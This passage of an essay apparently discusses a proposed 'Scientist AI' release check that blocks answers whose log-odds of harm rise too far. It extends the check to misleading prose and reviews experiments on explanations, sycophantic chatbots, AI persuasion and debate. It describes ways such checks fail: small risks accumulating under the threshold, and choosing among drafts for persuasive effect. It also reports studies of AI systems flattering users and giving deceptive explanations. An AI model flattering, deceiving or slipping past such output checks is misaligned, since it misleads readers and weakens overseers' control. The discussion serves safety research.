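In LawZero's toxin example, the chance of harm is 30% if the system releases its answer. Suppose the chance is 10% if the system withholds it, because the user might succeed anyway. The difference in log-odds is then $\Delta = -0.85 - (-2.20) = 1.35$, and a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer. Using log-odds makes the check sensitive to changes in the chance of rare disasters. A rise from 0.1% to 1% gives $\Delta = 2.31$, while a rise from 50% to 51% gives only 0.04, although the increase in percentage points is about the same.

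The formula treats release as an action, so the check concerns what would happen if the system gave this answer to this user. Past records could make releasing an answer look safer than it is. If a system had mostly answered harmless questions and refused dangerous ones, who had asked would be enough to explain why harm was rare after its answers.

Checking each claim before release also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. A patient who asks whether two medicines are dangerous together may take both if they get no reply, and Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis. They also leave it to people to specify the harm, which they call a very difficult normative question.

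Small risks can also add up. Suppose 20 answers each raise the log-odds of a harm by 0.2, and the increases are additive. Each increase is below a threshold of 0.5, so every answer passes, but together they raise a 0.1% chance of harm to about 5%. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers, though they leave the details to future work.

### Extending the release check to misleading prose

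The formula covers numerical answers, but the July paper also gives an example in which the Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies for severe harm. This screening could be extended to treat a false impression as the harm, though the paper does not propose this. The system would estimate the probability that a draft would leave a reader believing something false, and withhold the draft if that probability was too high. In principle, this could address tone, order and omission together, since all three matter because of their effect on what readers conclude.

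For this check to work, the baseline has to change from silence to a plain template, which is a better comparison because the system could always have used it. Suppose a false impression means that the patient's estimate of the drug's chances is more than ten percentage points away from 0.54. In this invented example, the hopeful patient has a 0.7 chance of being that far off if the system says nothing, 0.7 after reading the chat model's flattering reply, and 0.3 after reading the template. The flattering reply passes when compared with silence, because it adds no risk and $\Delta = 0$, but it fails when compared with the template, because $\Delta = 0.85 - (-0.85) = 1.70$.

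Someone also has to decide which beliefs to ask about. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, define misleading content as factually correct content whose implied meaning is false or unsupported. For instance, "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her" suggests the fight came first and helped cause the decision. If he had decided before the fight, the sentence is literally true but misleading. They propose "claim expansion", in which a language model lists the conclusions readers would probably draw and a checker verifies each one.

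The Predictor could rate these conclusions too. Suppose a reader of the migraine reply has a 0.6 chance of concluding that every trial so far was a success. There is a 0.8 chance that the company left an unsuccessful trial unpublished, so the reader has about a $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$ chance of reaching this conclusion and being wrong. This gives a probability that the draft misleads the reader by not mentioning the trial. The method would miss the problem if the language model failed to list that conclusion. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also invent irrelevant conclusions or reproduce social biases.

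Some cases remain difficult even with a complete list. A reader of "just $8,900" will conclude that the maximum is low, which is neither true nor false until someone chooses what to compare it with. A definition that rejected every draft that might give some reader a false idea would reject nearly all prose. A workable definition could cover only beliefs that matter for the reader's decision, and people would have to decide which those are.

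The check also needs an accurate model of readers. A pharmacologist and an anxious patient will draw different conclusions from the same paragraph, and the Predictor can only infer their beliefs. If it learned mostly from what people say they believe, its estimates could be wrong in ways the check would not detect. To find such errors, experimenters would have to compare its forecasts with what real readers concluded from the same drafts.

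Even an accurate model of readers could bring persuasion back if the system uses it to choose among drafts. A system that writes 100 drafts and releases the one predicted to leave the fewest false beliefs is choosing text for its effect on the reader. It could end up choosing a touching story, just as it could when training rewards readers' forecasts. Using the check only to reject a bad draft and send the template instead avoids most of this risk, but more readers then get the template.

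## What people do with a bare number and with an explanation

A template keeps praise and anecdotes out of an answer, but this helps a patient only if they use the remaining number sensibly. Nobody has tested whether people do so with a trained Predictor. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that gave people the same answer with and without reasons, and from experiments on how chatbots change people's minds. These suggest that reasons make an answer more convincing whether or not it is right, and that text helps people catch mistakes only under fairly special conditions.

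### Reasons make wrong answers more convincing too

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people for three tasks. In two of them, people judged whether a beer or book review was mostly positive, and in the third they answered logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. Participants got help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw reasons, which were highlighted passages in the reviews or short written arguments for the logic questions. About 100 people completed each version.

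The confidence figure was useful even without an explanation. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, while people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, more often than the AI itself. People who also saw highlights supporting the AI's answer were right 88% of the time. No kind of explanation did significantly better than the confidence figure alone on any of the tasks.

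This average hides a change in how people treated mistakes. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, reasons for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Suppose that reasons lead people to accept one more of every 100 correct answers and five more of every 100 wrong ones. (These figures are invented.) With an AI that is right 84% of the time on a question with two options, accuracy changes by

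$$0.84 \times 1 - 0.16 \times 5 = 0.04$$

percentage points. Overall accuracy looks the same, but people now miss more of the AI's errors, which matters a lot if errors are rare and expensive.

People still liked having good reasons. On the beer task, 70% of participants called the AI's help useful when they saw reasons written by a person, including reasons for the alternative whenever the AI's confidence was low, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence figure. The gap was similar on the other tasks. A developer who chose a format by asking users would therefore probably choose explanations, even if they didn't improve anyone's accuracy.

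A longer answer can also seem more credible. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely a chatbot's answers to exam and trivia questions were to be correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models. In one experiment, some answers came with a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words, and others with only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

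Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right. With long explanations, people rated a correct answer above a wrong one 54% of the time, compared with 57% with a single sentence and 50% for guessing. The scores were low partly because the study's design made the certainty expressed in the text unrelated to the model's actual confidence. But the long explanations also contained the model's arguments, and these didn't help people identify the correct answers.

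The models' internal probabilities ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations did so 59% to 60% of the time. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the internal probability, people's judgments improved. This is good evidence for showing readers the Predictor's number, because ordinary prose had lost most of the information in it. The matched wording didn't help people choose better answers themselves, though, since learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell them which one is right.

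### False answers with and without reasons

A number can mislead people even without an explanation. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI called the statement true or false, and participants could revise their answer. Some saw only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. About half of this feedback was wrong. The table gives the reported effects of wrong feedback on belief in news headlines, in points on the five-point scale.

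| Headline | Effect of a wrong label alone | Further effect of a false reason |
|---|---|---|
| False | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True | −1.72 | −0.72 |

False reasons clearly added to the damage, but the label alone accounted for about 70% of it in both rows. If a wrong probability works the same way, removing the explanation would remove only the smaller part of the damage. The comparison is imperfect because "This is TRUE" is a much stronger statement than "0.54", so readers should respond to it more strongly.

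False explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that false explanations may benefit from novelty and emotional content, as fake news does. Another possible reason is that honest feedback often agrees with what a reader already thinks, which leaves little to revise, while false feedback more often contradicts it. The researchers did not preregister this analysis, so the claim in the paper's title is less secure than the figures in the table.

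(The trivia half of the experiment needs more caution. One of the paper's examples counts "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the correct explanation, that flight recorders are bright orange, as deceptive.)

People who trusted the AI more gave more weight to its wrong labels. People who scored high on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better protected, and those who said they knew a lot about a false headline were slightly more likely to be misled by a false explanation of it. So it would be risky to rely on readers to correct a misleading answer, whatever its format.

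### Persuasion by the number of claims

Chatbots persuade people mainly by giving them a lot of information, according to the largest study of the subject. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about a political issue and measured how far each conversation shifted their agreement with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100.

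Talking with GPT-4o shifted opinions 2.9 points more than reading a 200-word message it had written, a 41% larger effect. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points, or 52%. More than a third of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the models different instructions. Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values did less well, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

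Many of these claims were wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the errors don't seem to be why people were persuaded, since telling a version of Llama 3.1 to make information up lowered its accuracy without making it more persuasive.

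This finding is a problem for a system that checks prose claim by claim, because a draft with 25 true claims on one side could probably persuade readers as well as one that included false claims. Limiting the number of claims would address this more directly.

The experiment also tested choosing text for its effect on readers. In one condition, a second model predicted which of at least 12 replies would change the user's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one. For open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. A release check that chose the most effective of many drafts would use the same basic method, but the goal would be accurate beliefs.

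Newer models may be even more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with several groups of people, including elite debaters, four of them world champions. None of these studies tested a bare probability, which lacks the supporting claims and conversation that went with the largest shifts.

### Agreement in a neutral voice

A reply that agrees with people still affects them when its warmth is removed. Cheng and colleagues studied sycophancy and personal conflicts in experiments published in *Science* in March 2026. The 2,405 participants received either a reply that took their side or one that said they were in the wrong. About two-thirds of them imagined being someone whom Reddit readers had blamed in a dispute. The other 800 discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

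| Experiment | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral reply | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to be from an AI or a person | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

Rewriting a neutral, machine-like reply in the tone of a close friend did not significantly change either outcome, and neither did telling people that a person had written it. So a template with no flattering words could still do this kind of harm if it gave a biased judgment. The effects were also larger among people who saw the adviser as more objective. A probability may look more objective than a friendly paragraph, so an inflated probability could be especially convincing, but nobody in these experiments saw a number.

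In the 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues reported that participants preferred the replies that agreed with them, rating these replies 9% higher in quality and saying they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. This is the evidence for "dependence" in the paper's title, but it shows what people intended after one session and doesn't establish that they came to depend on the system.

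The size of these effects depends on what the researchers compared. In the live chats, they instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's conduct as justified and the other to treat it as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The 25% is therefore the gap between support and criticism, and some of it may come from the criticism. An experiment by Hall and Hart with 438 people added an unmodified chatbot, which had much the same effects as the agreeing one. Lee (2026) reports in a Korean-language article, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, that people enjoyed the agreeing chatbot most but felt they learned more from the one that challenged them.

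But advice can flatter people and still improve their thinking. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. The AI flattered users and gave more arguments for what they already favored, yet on average its advice moved them away from their initial leanings. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect. Participants also didn't prefer the more sycophantic versions, contrary to the results on personal conflicts. People may want support more when they have fallen out with somebody than when they face an ordinary choice.

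Schwardmann's explanation is that the information in the advice generally outweighed the flattery. Giving only the number, 0.54, would remove both. For example, a patient who has never thought about side effects won't start thinking about them after seeing only the probability that a drug works.

### Readers who ignore the figure or lean on it

Readers don't seem to trust people much less for reporting numerical uncertainty. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) studied how people respond when told that a figure is uncertain, on subjects such as immigration and global warming. They found that people noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number and its source only slightly less, and that most of this loss came from uncertainty expressed in words.

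The Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* describes five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. It reports that the best results came from calling a figure an estimate and giving its range. This supports a renderer that prints numbers instead of vague hedges, but only indirectly, because a range around an immigration figure is easier to picture than a 0.54 chance that a single statement is true.

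People may trust a number without using it. Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI and analyzed 409 of the replies. In these, 22% said they had mostly ignored it, and another 25% said they had made up their own minds before checking it. Only 22% mentioned using the confidence figure, though the question was open-ended, so others may have used it without saying so. People ignored the AI most on the book reviews, where its answers were seldom better than their own.

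Some participants turned the figure into a simple rule. One wrote of the AI, which was called Marvin in the experiment, "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it." A reader with this rule treats 0.84 and 0.54 alike but responds to a rise from 0.84 to 0.86. A slight bias in the Predictor could then change the reader's decision, much as it can change which phrase is chosen from a fixed scale of words.

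Other readers may anchor on the figure, which means staying too close to the first number they see. Many participants in the review tasks looked at the AI's answer before reading the review. More of them worked out their own answer first on the logic questions, where the AI's answer appeared separately on the screen. This suggests that asking patients for their own estimate before showing them the Predictor's would be an easy precaution. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't measure how strongly people anchor on a number.

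### When text helps people catch a mistake

Readers can't easily correct a bare probability because they can't see what it takes into account. Suppose a doctor sees that a migraine drug has a 0.54 chance of beating a placebo, and knows that patients in the trial could tell the two apart by taste. With only the number, the doctor can't tell whether the system has already allowed for this. If the answer also shows that the chance is 0.7 if the trial was properly blinded and 0.3 if it wasn't, the doctor can lower the estimate to 0.3.

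Few readers use explanations to check an AI's reasoning. In the replies that Bansal and colleagues analyzed, 42% of the people who had seen explanations said they used them, but only 5% said they used them for this purpose. About 9% said they used them to read faster.

Explanations helped more when people had the skills to see what was wrong with them. On the book reviews, where most people could spot most of the AI's mistakes unaided, the highlights improved accuracy by about 5% over the confidence figure alone on the questions the AI got wrong. In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, a false explanation whose conclusion didn't follow from its premises raised belief in a false headline by 0.35 points less than a logically valid one. Readers can therefore notice an invalid argument, but that doesn't protect them from a valid one with a false premise they can't check.

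An opponent can do some of the checking for the person judging an explanation. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. In a debate, two copies of a model that had read the story each argued for one of the answers. In the one-sided version, called consultancy, a single model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, and the judge could see or ask follow-up questions. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

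| Judge | No help | One-sided advice | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate also made people's stated confidence more accurate. When they were at least 75% sure of a judgment, they were right 94% of the time. When Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive arguments, language model judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate with one-sided advice. Persuasive skill is not always harmful, because a skilled debater on the right side can expose the other's mistakes.

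In these debates, a program checked every quotation against the story and marked the genuine ones, and judges were told to trust only those. Khan and colleagues point out that without the marks, the debater on the wrong side could have made up a different story. They also cite two 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues, run under less favorable conditions, in which one or two turns of debate between people didn't help readers answer hard questions about a text.

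For Scientist AI, this favors showing the strongest statement on each side with a probability next to it. The probability would play the same role as a mark showing that a quotation is genuine, but it is a weaker guarantee because a reader has to take the Predictor's 0.6 on trust, whereas anyone can check a quotation against the story.

In the same paper, a language model that could read the whole story answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, more than people did by judging debates, though on a partly different set of questions. So when a reader has good grounds to trust a system, accepting its bare answer may work better than weighing arguments about it. Text is most valuable when those grounds are missing, for instance because nobody has tested the system on similar questions, but one-sided text is also most dangerous then.

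The number with a plain template is probably the safest format for most patients when the Predictor has a long record of accurate forecasts on the subject. When it has no such record, a few opposing reasons are worth including even though they leave more room for rhetoric, particularly for a reader like the doctor who can check some of them. No experiment has compared these formats directly. A useful one would include some deliberately wrong probabilities and measure how often readers of each format noticed them.

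### Text generators trained in other ways

Most of the text in these experiments came from chatbots trained on human approval. An Explainer or renderer trained differently might flatter less often, so the sycophancy rates of current chatbots may not apply to it. But the effects on readers would still apply, because a reply that tells someone they did nothing wrong affects them the same way however the program learned to write it.

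Explanations can make wrong answers more convincing even when they don't come from a system trained to please. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, they came from simple text classifiers and from people. Danry and colleagues had GPT-3 complete sentences that began "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", then selected the best results. Their study shows what a false explanation can do, but not how often a system would produce one without being instructed to deceive.

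Persuasion can also come from imitation alone. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a set of open models only to imitate ordinary conversations, with no reward for approval or persuasion, and the models still changed people's minds when told to. Larger models were more persuasive. Some influence of approval could remain, because such conversations may come from chatbots that had learned to please. Later training also mattered, since two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness.

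The most encouraging result is also the least certain to carry over, because Khan and colleagues note that their debaters had been trained on human feedback, which tends to make models better at arguing for correct answers than for wrong ones. They consider it unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. An Explainer trained without human feedback might avoid the flattery, but it might also be no better at defending true answers than false ones.
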